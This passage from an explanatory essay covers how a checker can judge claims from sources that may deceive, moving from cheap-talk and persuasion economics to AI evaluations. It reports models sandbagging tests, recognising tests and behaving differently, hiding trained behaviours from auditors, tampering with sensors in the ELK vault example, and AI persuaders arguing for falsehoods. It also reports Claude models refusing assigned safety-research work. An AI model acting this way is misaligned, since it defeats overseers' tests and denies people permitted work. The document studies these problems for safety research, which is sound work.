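Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, developed the standard model of cheap talk. A better-informed sender sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that the sender will in effect report only a range within which the truth lies. (Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a corrigendum, but the theorem is correct.)

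Suppose a manager knows the right budget for a project. His director knows only that it is between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. She wants to grant the right amount, and he always wants $10,000 more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the grant and the amount they prefer. If she believed any exact figure he gave, he would overstate the right budget by $10,000, so she can't take his exact figures at face value.

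He can still tell her credibly whether the right budget is above or below $30,000. She then grants the middle of the range he reports, which is $15,000 if he says "low" and $65,000 if he says "high". A manager whose project needs exactly $30,000 would like to get $40,000, which is equally far from both grants, so managers who need less prefer to say "low" and those who need more prefer to say "high". With this amount of bias, he can't credibly be more specific. If he wanted an extra $25,000 or more, she could learn nothing from what he said.

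Talk between people whose interests partly agree can be informative but vague, and it becomes more precise as their interests get closer. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, also covers senders who want the same action whatever the truth is, in which case cheap talk conveys nothing. Job applicants who could raise their pay just by claiming to be skilled would all do so, so employers would ignore the claim.

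Many claims a checker has to assess come from sources that would make them even if they were false. A seller wants the sale whether or not the product works, and a source that gains only if its claim is accepted will report "there are no clashes" about every timetable. In the earlier calculation, the claim had some value only because the source might share the checker's aims, with probability 1 − d.

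### Evidence that a source can withhold but not forge

The checker can learn more if the source has evidence that it can't fake. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can report or conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. This may be because the buyer can verify the data or the law punishes false advertising. Sanford Grossman published a similar analysis the same year.

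Suppose a laboratory has given each appliance in a shop a certificate with a rating from 1 to 5, and all five ratings are equally common. If no sellers showed their certificates, buyers would expect an average rating of 3, so sellers of appliances rated 5 would rather show theirs. Once they do, the remaining appliances average only 2.5, so sellers of those rated 4 and 3 show their certificates too. The rest then average 1.5, so sellers of those rated 2 do the same, and buyers can conclude that anyone who doesn't show a certificate is selling an appliance rated 1.

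If a buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller withholds, the seller's best response is to disclose everything, even though he cares only about the sale. Economists call this process unravelling, and Milgrom calls the buyer's assumption extreme scepticism.

A checker can use the same strategy on a deceptive source. The conference organiser can ask for the records behind every item in the timetable and treat a missing record as a clash. But unravelling depends on several conditions:

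- Disclosure has to cost the source little or nothing.
- The checker has to notice when something is missing.
- She has to know that the source has the evidence. If some appliances have no rating, the seller of a 1 can pretend that his is one of them.
- The parties have to agree on what counts as good news.

Some facts can also be proved in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show that she plays at least as well as she just did, but she can't prove that this was her best, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose.

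Milgrom also asks when a buyer should rely on a salesman and when he should pay to gather his own information. When unravelling works, the buyer learns everything the salesman knows without paying to investigate. If one of the conditions fails, he again has to compare what he can learn from the salesman with what he could find out alone.

### Persuasion by choosing what to investigate

A source can also mislead by choosing what to look for, without lying or hiding anything it has found. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants and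 how he designed the investigation.

A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30 guilty defendants out of 100. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. When the judge sees a result pointing to guilt, the chance of guilt is 50%, which makes the two verdicts equally good. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in that case, so she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants. The prosecutor could make her strictly prefer conviction by strengthening the evidence very slightly.

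| Out of 100 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with the prosecutor's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty and convicted | 0 | 30 |
| Guilty and acquitted | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent and acquitted | 70 | 40 |
| Innocent and convicted | 0 | 30 |
| Right verdicts | 70 | 70 |

Without the prosecutor, the judge would acquit everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence, and she would be right 70 times, the same as with him. The investigation contains real information, but the prosecutor has designed it so that he gets all the benefit. Her errors change from freeing 30 guilty people to convicting 30 innocent ones, which she considers equally bad in this example. If she thought convicting an innocent person was worse, she would demand stronger evidence, and the prosecutor would give her just enough to meet the new standard.

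### When listening can do harm

The judge is no better off, but she is no worse off either. This holds quite generally, for much the same reason as Kosoy's argument that a checker can always ignore a claim and solve the problem herself. For each message *m* that the source might send, she can pick the action *a* with the highest expected value *u* given that message. Averaged over all the messages, the result is at least as good as choosing one action without listening:

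Σ P(m) · max E[u(a) | m] ≥ max E[u(a)],

where each maximum is over her possible actions and the sum is over the messages. If no message were worth acting on, she could take the same action every time and would lose nothing. With a rejected timetable or an acquitted defendant she may still turn out to be wrong in a particular case, since the result concerns averages.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. The checker has to know the source's strategy, including how likely it is to deceive her and how it would do so. She has to update her beliefs correctly and then act on her own aims. Listening must take none of her time or resources, and her decision to listen must not change the facts, as it would if the source planted clashes in the timetable only because it expected her to take its word.

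The source can therefore harm her only if at least one of these premises is false. The most likely to be false are that she understands the source's intentions and that she reasons perfectly. If she thinks d is 0.1, she expects to be right 86% of the time when she follows the source. If d is really 0.5, she will be right 50% of the time, although she could have been right 70% of the time alone.

The prosecutor could do far more damage to a judge who misunderstood him. If she believed that his investigations never pointed to an innocent person, he could design one that pointed to guilt every time. She would then convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30. Fudenberg and Liang's doctor is in a similar position, because she acts on the AI's report as if it were true.

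Standard models of cheap talk and disclosure exclude this kind of mistake. In Sobel's survey, an equilibrium requires the receiver's beliefs to accurately reflect how the sender behaves, at least for messages the sender actually uses. The models are good at showing how a conflict of interest destroys information between people who understand each other, but experiments are needed to find out how often real people misjudge a source.

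### What tests reveal when the AI may have something to hide

The value of a claim depends heavily on the source's intent, so researchers try to estimate the intent of particular AI models. One way is to test a model before giving it more freedom. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies what such tests can achieve when nobody knows the model's preferences or abilities. "Preferences" can be read as shorthand for consistent behaviour, in which case the theory doesn't depend on whether an AI wants anything.

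They assume that an AI is like Sobel's pianist. A capable model can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but a weak model can't pass a test beyond its ability. In one of their examples, a company tests a model and then limits what the model may do.

Suppose the limit is on spending, the right amount is somewhere between $0 and $1 million, and the model is biased toward overspending by a fixed amount. In one case that Bergemann and colleagues plot, more capable models have a stronger bias. On this scale, the most capable model has a bias of $300,000, and a company that knew this would limit the model to $700,000. A weaker model that can handle at most $800,000 has a bias of $220,000, and its ideal limit would be $780,000. The most capable model can therefore raise its limit by $80,000 by doing worse on the test.

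The company can prevent this only by never giving a lower-scoring model a looser limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias grows with ability, testing is no better for the company than setting one limit for every model. When more capable models have less bias, testing works as well as knowing the truth, because a strong model has no reason to hide its ability and a weak one can't pretend to be strong. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylised, and nobody knows which of the two cases is closer to real AI systems.

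Researchers can also test for misbehaviour directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the tools' output. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. One task might be to write training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, which the assistant could sabotage by quietly doing the work badly.

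A language model graded the results and flagged a few possible cases of sabotage. People then read some of the flagged transcripts and judged them all to be false alarms. Usually the assistant had chosen a less effective approach but given a reasonable justification for it. The testers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. Sometimes they objected to the work's purpose, for example by saying that models should be able to report wrongdoing. Other times they said that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training without human oversight. An open refusal may be inconvenient, but it doesn't deceive the user about whether the work is done.

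### Why good behaviour in a test may not carry over

If a model recognises a test, it may behave differently than it would in real use. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without a separate reasoning stage and in 36.3% with one. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. Models often mentioned a possible test but went on to treat the situation as real. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning.

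Souly and colleagues also compared their simulations with records of how AISI staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On ordinary tasks, most of the models were worse than chance at telling the two apart, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use, and their explanations often cited how unusually sensitive the situations were. More realistic tools and users can't entirely solve this, because a test of behaviour in sensitive situations has to put the model in one. Equally sensitive real work might raise the same suspicion, in which case the test would still be informative.

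Fudenberg and Liang summarise a 2024 theoretical result by Chen and others. If an AI can't tell tests from real tasks, has imperfect recall and faces enough tests, the person in charge can do as well as if the AI were known to be trustworthy, because a deceptive AI either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. The AISI results suggest that the models could recognise at least some of the tests that mattered most. Bergemann and colleagues cite later evidence from Anthropic that Claude Opus 5 can distinguish tests from real use when asked, although it rarely mentions this in more realistic tests.

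Suppose a model went through 300 independent scenarios without sabotaging any. If it behaved the same way everywhere, a checker could be 95% confident that it would sabotage no more than about 1% of similar tasks. But a model that sabotages only when confident that nobody will catch it, or only after a particular trigger, could produce the same 300 clean results. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss both kinds of model. As a possible short-term approach, they suggest trying much harder to provoke misbehaviour while keeping the scenarios realistic.

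## Checking when the facts or the place of the lie are hidden

The AISI testers could examine what each model did in a test, but not what it would have done elsewhere. Other checkers face similar gaps for different reasons. Sometimes a checker can't observe the fact a claim is about, as when a speaker has privately agreed to be in another city on the day of the conference, though a phone call could reveal this. Sometimes she could check any part of the claim but doesn't know which part is false or missing, as with one clash in a long timetable, which enough checking would find. And sometimes there is no agreed test for a good answer, as when the organiser asks whether the timetable will make for a lively conference, which neither a phone call nor more checking would settle.

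### A vault that only looks safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a checker who can't see the fact she cares about. In its example, an AI system operates a vault full of machinery that protects a diamond. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted video and rate it. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

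A sequence gets a high rating if it stops a thief, but also if the thief takes the diamond and the camera has been tampered with so that it still shows the diamond in place. Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and his co-authors think installing them is sensible. But they don't want to rely on cameras alone, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way to fake what all of them show.

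The predictor can forecast the false picture only if its calculations reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information about the tampering the model's latent knowledge. They consider training a second component, the *reporter*, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the right answers only for cases they fully understand, so they would train the reporter on those cases and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

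This training could produce two very different reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* outputs what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put, in plain view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it, in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
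| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and that case can't appear correctly labelled in the training data because human labellers would mark it "safe". Both reporters get perfect scores on all the other cases, so a million more of those wouldn't help. If people mislabel ten cases in a thousand, the direct translator appears to get ten wrong while the human simulator matches every label, so training favours the simulator.

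A human simulator is no better than the unaided baseline in the cases where the checker needs help. Without a reporter, she would watch the video and conclude that the diamond is safe. She reaches the same conclusion with the simulator, perhaps more confidently, because a system with access to the predictor's calculations appears to confirm it.

The trainers could occasionally open the vault and correct the labels, which would expose the original simulator. But a reporter that predicts what a person would believe *after* opening the vault would still pass, and would miss a fake diamond good enough to fool that person. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of richer training sets and argue that none solves the problem.

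Their argument shows that this kind of training can fail, not that it will. They reject a method if they can find any plausible case in which it goes wrong, however unlikely. They also see a reason for hope, which is that the predictor has already worked out what is going on, so translating its information may be the most natural way to answer. How easy that is depends on how far its concepts are from ours. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, a reporter can find the diamond by looking through the points, but more alien concepts might have no simple translation. Lie detectors that read a model's internal states raise a similar question about what they have learned to detect.

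### When looking is possible but expensive

The checker can often observe the fact if she spends the time. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly 2,100 questions on medicine, economics and general knowledge, and collected 11,943 claims for which it cited a single YouTube video as evidence. Three AI judges from different companies then compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

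Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims had no proper support in the video, depending on the judge and the subject. The range is wide mainly because one judge, GPT-5.2, was much stricter about exaggeration. Few of these claims contradicted the video outright. More often they overstated what it showed or added a detail it didn't contain, such as an exact date or a name. Some may still be true, since the model could have learned the detail elsewhere.

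Nothing in the audit suggests that Gemini was trying to mislead anyone, but these errors are still hard for a user to catch. A precise figure makes a claim sound better supported, and checking a video may take minutes or hours, while searching a web page for a phrase takes seconds. A deceptive source could exploit this difference by citing a web page for each true claim and a three-hour recording for the false one.

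The judges' results also depended on what material they had. Transcripts leave out whatever appears only on screen, so Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave one judge the videos for 997 claims, about half of which it had marked as unsupported from the transcripts alone. With the videos, it accepted 62.6% of the claims, about 125 more than before, so roughly a quarter of the flagged claims in this sample now passed.

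### How many spot checks are enough

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used machines to check every claim. A person who has to watch the videos herself will usually check a sample. If a share *p* of a very large number of claims is false and she picks *n* of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of the items are false, a checker who picks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false item. When falsehoods are rarer, she needs roughly 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of items that are false. In a small collection she needs fewer, because she never has to check the same item twice.

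| False claims | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% of a very large number | 59 |
| 10 out of 200 | 51 |
| 0.5% of a very large number | 598 |
| 1 out of 200 | 190 |

In a timetable with 200 requirements, ten clashes are therefore far easier to detect than the single clash discussed earlier. If each check requires watching half an hour of video, 59 checks take about 30 hours and 598 take about 300 hours.

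If the checker picks items at random, a source can't hide its lies where the checker won't look, but it can still lower its chance of being caught by telling fewer. A careless assistant might leave ten clashes in the timetable, while a saboteur who wants to ruin one session needs only one. The same 51 checks are therefore a good test of the assistant's work but would miss the saboteur's clash about three times in four.

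Finding one false claim also doesn't show her where the others are. In a timetable with ten clashes, she finds two or three of them on average with 51 checks. That is enough reason to send the timetable back, but if she corrects only those, seven or eight remain.

She can do better if she knows which claims matter most. Suppose the bookkeeper misreported one payment of $1 million and honestly reported 99 payments of $1,000. Checking ten payments at random would miss the lie 90% of the time. Picking one dollar at random and checking the payment it belongs to would reach the large payment 91% of the time. Accountants use this method, called monetary unit sampling. It works because the size of each payment is visible in advance. It is harder to apply to code, where a line that opens a way into a company's network may look no more important than the lines around it.

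### What the source left out

Spot checks cover only what the source has provided. If the organiser's AI system leaves a talk off the timetable, she could check all 200 entries, find them all correct, and still not notice the omission. To find the missing talk, she has to start from a list that the source didn't write, such as her own letters accepting speakers, and look for each speaker in the timetable. Financial auditors similarly check in both directions. They trace recorded payments back to invoices to find invented payments, and trace invoices forward to the accounts to find omitted ones.

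A source can also deceive by reporting only some of its results. Suppose a company runs 60 trials of a drug that does nothing, and each trial has a 5% chance of making it look effective. On average, three trials will succeed by luck. If the company publishes only those three, a checker can confirm every figure in them and still wrongly conclude that the drug works. A public register of trials helps because the company has to list each trial before it knows the result.

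Without an independent list, the checker has to work out what a complete answer would contain. For an unfamiliar subject, that may take as much expertise as writing one.

### Audits by people who don't know the secret

Nobody has a list of everything an AI model might do, so an auditor looking for hidden behaviour has to decide where to search. In a *blind audit*, researchers test whether auditors can find such behaviour when the auditors don't know whether the system hides anything, or what it hides. Marks and others ran one in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective.

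In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used the method to test a lighter version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two benign. An automated auditing agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had up to two hours to study the results.

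The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right only 1 time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But five models and one auditor are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in the individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. A few high scores barely change an average. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 9 for suspicious behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.03. The two benign models also misbehaved erratically, so their averages were about as high. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Treutlein and colleagues say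 the agent would have found them without him if the saboteurs had been compared with the much better-behaved model that Anthropic sells. They didn't test Bowman without the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped him.

Most importantly, nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and all three sometimes sabotaged work openly. In some transcripts they stated their intention. They also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model would be much harder to catch if it did slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

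In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied models that do conceal something. They trained variants of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattering users, and then trained them not to confess. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and trained against confession at two strengths, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

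When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, in which another model wrote a varied set of texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, the success rate was above 80% on models that had learned from documents. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. So the same investigator did worse as the suspects became better at concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had turned up. Similarly, Anthropic's agent flagged sabotage in single transcripts but then left it out of its reports.

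Even 58% probably overstates how well an investigator would do in a real audit. The investigator had ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it ran no risk of flagging a normal model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed models that hid their abilities with models that did not. Human auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after they received more powerful methods.

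### Research that has no clear test

In these audits the researchers knew the right answer and could mark the auditors' work, but for some questions nobody can reliably mark the answers. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could make AI-generated safety research dangerously misleading even if no AI intends to deceive anyone.

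Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus without being able to state exactly what makes it one. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

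They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. For each generation, people and agents combine the research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of their own. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first generation isn't scheming. They think the assessment can still go wrong, for the following reasons:

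1. Researchers can't safely measure how a very capable AI would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.
2. Deciding what that evidence shows is a fuzzy task that people often misjudge.
3. Agents trained to win people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.
4. Even correct results may share assumptions, so ten of them may amount to much less than ten separate pieces of evidence.
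5. If the assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the mistake.

The third step doesn't require any intent. Suppose a batch of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. After review, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, so the subtle share has risen from a fifth to more than two-thirds because reviewers removed most of the obvious ones. Training on the reviewers' verdicts would strengthen the effect. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes people wouldn't expect, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.

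For the fourth step, they imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming but share an assumption nobody has questioned. Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a checker starts out thinking that scheming and not scheming are equally likely. Each paper would certainly be reassuring if the agent weren't scheming, and would be reassuring half the time if it were. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%:

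(1/2)¹⁰ ÷ (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) = 1/1,025.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would be reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 17%, and ninety more papers based on the same assumption would barely change it. Even if every paper accurately describes its own experiment, the checker would underestimate this probability by a factor of more than 150 if she treated the papers as independent.

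### Objections and replies

How bad people are at judging such research is open to dispute. Bowkis and colleagues point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They accept that physics corrected itself, but credit this to physicists being able to keep testing their ideas. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about at least part of the field. Although he thinks some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, he argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. His argument is strongest for experiments whose results other teams can reproduce, and weaker for judgements about what those results imply for a system that doesn't exist yet.

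In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for his AISI colleagues, Charlie Griffin supports the claim that nobody can learn safely from mistakes. He describes a trade-off between safe tests and direct ones. Testing a new drug in a petri dish can't hurt anyone, but the results may not predict how the drug affects patients. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can test it with a pretend trading account and then a real one, where failure is costly but bearable. But nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence and then adjust the design after the catastrophe.

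One reader replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, and that the gaps between successive models are getting smaller. If each generation closely resembles the last, lessons from one should mostly apply to the next. Griffin lists continuity as something the disagreement may depend on. Small steps make each assessment easier, but the plan needs a long series of assessments. If each had an independent 98% chance of being right, there would be only a 67% chance that 20 in a row were right.

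Another reader thought Bowkis and colleagues exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. He argued that people who know AI-generated research contains hidden mistakes will trust it less, so millions of AI-generated papers might influence them only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm, in his view, would be wasted effort. A co-author agreed that bad evidence is probably a central problem.

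It is sensible for the checker to distrust each paper, but she also has to distrust the assumption they share. Suppose that, in the example above, she discounts every paper so that each multiplies the odds of "not scheming" by 1.5 instead of 2. Ten papers still bring her estimate of the probability of scheming down to 1.7%, a tenth of what it should be. To reach 17%, she would have to treat each paper as almost worthless, and then another ten would make her overconfident again.

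A reader who tests physical systems such as robots suggested that counting could replace some of the overall judgement. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered and keep looking for kinds of situation they have missed. He conceded that this wouldn't show whether the tests measure the right thing, and that it works least well when a system behaves differently because somebody is testing it.

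Others doubted that better bookkeeping would be enough. One compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely loans were to fail together. Their calculations were reasonable given those data, and more careful aggregation would probably not have revealed that the period was unrepresentative.

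Bowkis and colleagues propose studying these problems on questions that have a known answer. Researchers could give non-experts tasks that experts can mark reliably, or use research projects finished too recently for the AI to have learned about them in training. They could also ask an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and see which ones reviewers catch with another AI's help. Comparing these reviewers with a second group that checked the same papers without help would show whether the AI's help improved accuracy.

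## How misleading help changes people's accuracy

Other researchers have made this kind of comparison on simpler questions, such as quiz items and news headlines. People answer the questions on their own, and either the same people or different people answer them with help that may be misleading.

### Explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people online to judge 20 statements each. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Participants first rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. The verdict was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large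 language model.

One true headline said that rats had besieged a New York restaurant and attacked the staff. The deceptive explanation called the headline false on the grounds that it came from a British tabloid citing unnamed managers and that no reliable outlet had reported the story. The explanation reads like a careful fact-check, and nothing in its text reveals that it is wrong.

Deceptive explanations of headlines lowered people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, compared with the ratings they gave before seeing the AI's verdict. Accuracy here means how close a rating came to the truth, not the share of headlines people judged correctly. The earlier ratings were quick first impressions, and a separate group with time to look the stories up might have done much better.

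Most of the effect came from the false label. The label alone lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.7 points on the five-point scale and raised belief in false ones by about 0.7. With a deceptive explanation added, the shifts were about 2.4 and 1.0, so the label accounts for roughly 70% of the effect on headlines. For trivia, adding an explanation made no significant difference.

The trivia results need some caution because the paper's example of a trivia item is mislabeled. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed that explanation ended up better informed.

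Danry and colleagues also looked for people who were harder to mislead. People who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, were not significantly harder to mislead. People who said they knew a lot about a headline believed false ones slightly more after a deceptive explanation. However, people believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the explanation didn't support its own conclusion. A deceptive source can avoid this drop in belief by reasoning correctly from invented facts.

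The experimenters told participants only at the end that some of the feedback was deceptive. Until then, moving towards the AI's verdict was fairly reasonable, because people expect a fact-checking tool to be right more often than not. In terms of the earlier calculation, *d* was actually about 0.5, and participants had little reason to suspect it.

### Persuaders in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of these, a separate group of 180 worked alone, 354 exchanged messages with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for right answers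 and human persuaders for convincing them.

In a follow-up, a third of the quiz takers worked alone and the rest faced DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company. Some of the questions were different, so this study has its own baseline.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | When it argued for the right answer | When it argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
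| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

Human persuaders raised accuracy when they argued for the truth exactly as much as they lowered it when they argued against it. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1, but each figure has a margin of error of four or five points, so the loss may not really be larger than the gain. The gap is wider for DeepSeek, which raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5.

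Quiz takers working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong. Claude's truthful arguments reduced those errors by about 41%, while its deceptive arguments reduced the number of right answers by only about 22%. Truthful arguments were therefore nearly twice as effective, relative to the number of answers they could change. But people started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so the deceptive arguments did at least as much harm as the truthful ones did good. Better-informed quiz takers would have had even more right answers to lose.

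These results also give a rough break-even point. If a persuader lies on a share *d* of questions, Claude's help is worth having only while

12.2(1 − d) > 15.1d,

which means that *d* must be below about 0.45. For DeepSeek the limit is about 0.32. Both limits come from an experiment in which half the arguments were lies. If a source lied less often, people would probably trust it more, which would increase both the gain from its honest answers and the loss from its lies.

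Unlike the participants in the headline study, these quiz takers were warned that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". They knew that the partner could be a human or an AI, but not that it would argue for the wrong answer half the time. They weren't allowed to search the web, so they had to judge each argument by what they already knew.

### Why people don't simply ignore a bad argument

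The quiz takers facing DeepSeek scored about five points lower on average than people who had no help, although a checker who understood her source and reasoned perfectly would do no worse on average by listening.

An explanation can persuade people simply by having the form of a reason. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues asked people queuing for a photocopier to let someone go ahead with five pages. About 60% agreed to a bare request. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost the same share as when she said she was in a rush. When she had twenty pages to copy, the empty explanation no longer helped. People seem to examine reasons more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them, and most online experiments ask for judgements that inconvenience participants very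 little.

It can also be hard to discard information after learning that it is worthless. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students invented scores for how well they could tell authentic documents from fakes. They then explained that the scores were unrelated to the students' answers. Students given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low ones. Perhaps the high scorers had already thought of reasons why they were good at the task, and those reasons seemed just as convincing without the scores. Similarly, a checker may decide to ignore an AI's verdict on a timetable but still remember its plausible explanation of why two sessions can't overlap.

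Liu and colleagues also examined whether the wording of the arguments helped explain Claude's persuasiveness. Claude's messages on each question averaged about 70 words, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. Claude also used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often, and persuaders who used more of these words tended to win over more people. People followed Claude roughly 8 points more often than they followed human persuaders, but in the team's statistical model, these words account for only about 1.5 of those points. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so confident wording is probably a small part of the explanation.

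The quiz takers did become more sceptical. With each question, they became 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, or about 14 points by the tenth question. They didn't become significantly less likely to follow its truthful arguments. After they had caught Claude out, by staying at least 80% sure of a right answer while it argued against that answer, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who stay that confident may be harder to persuade in general, but Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders.

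This learning depended on the experimenters choosing the lies at random. Some lies were about questions the quiz taker could already answer, which revealed that Claude was lying. A source that chose when to lie could avoid lying on those questions. Ten questions also give people little time to build or lose trust. Both AI persuaders are old models, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that each new generation was more persuasive than the last, so current models may produce larger gains and losses.

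### When training rewards convincing mistakes

The experimenters in these studies deliberately had the AI argue for falsehoods. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training could make wrong answers more convincing even when nobody asks for that.

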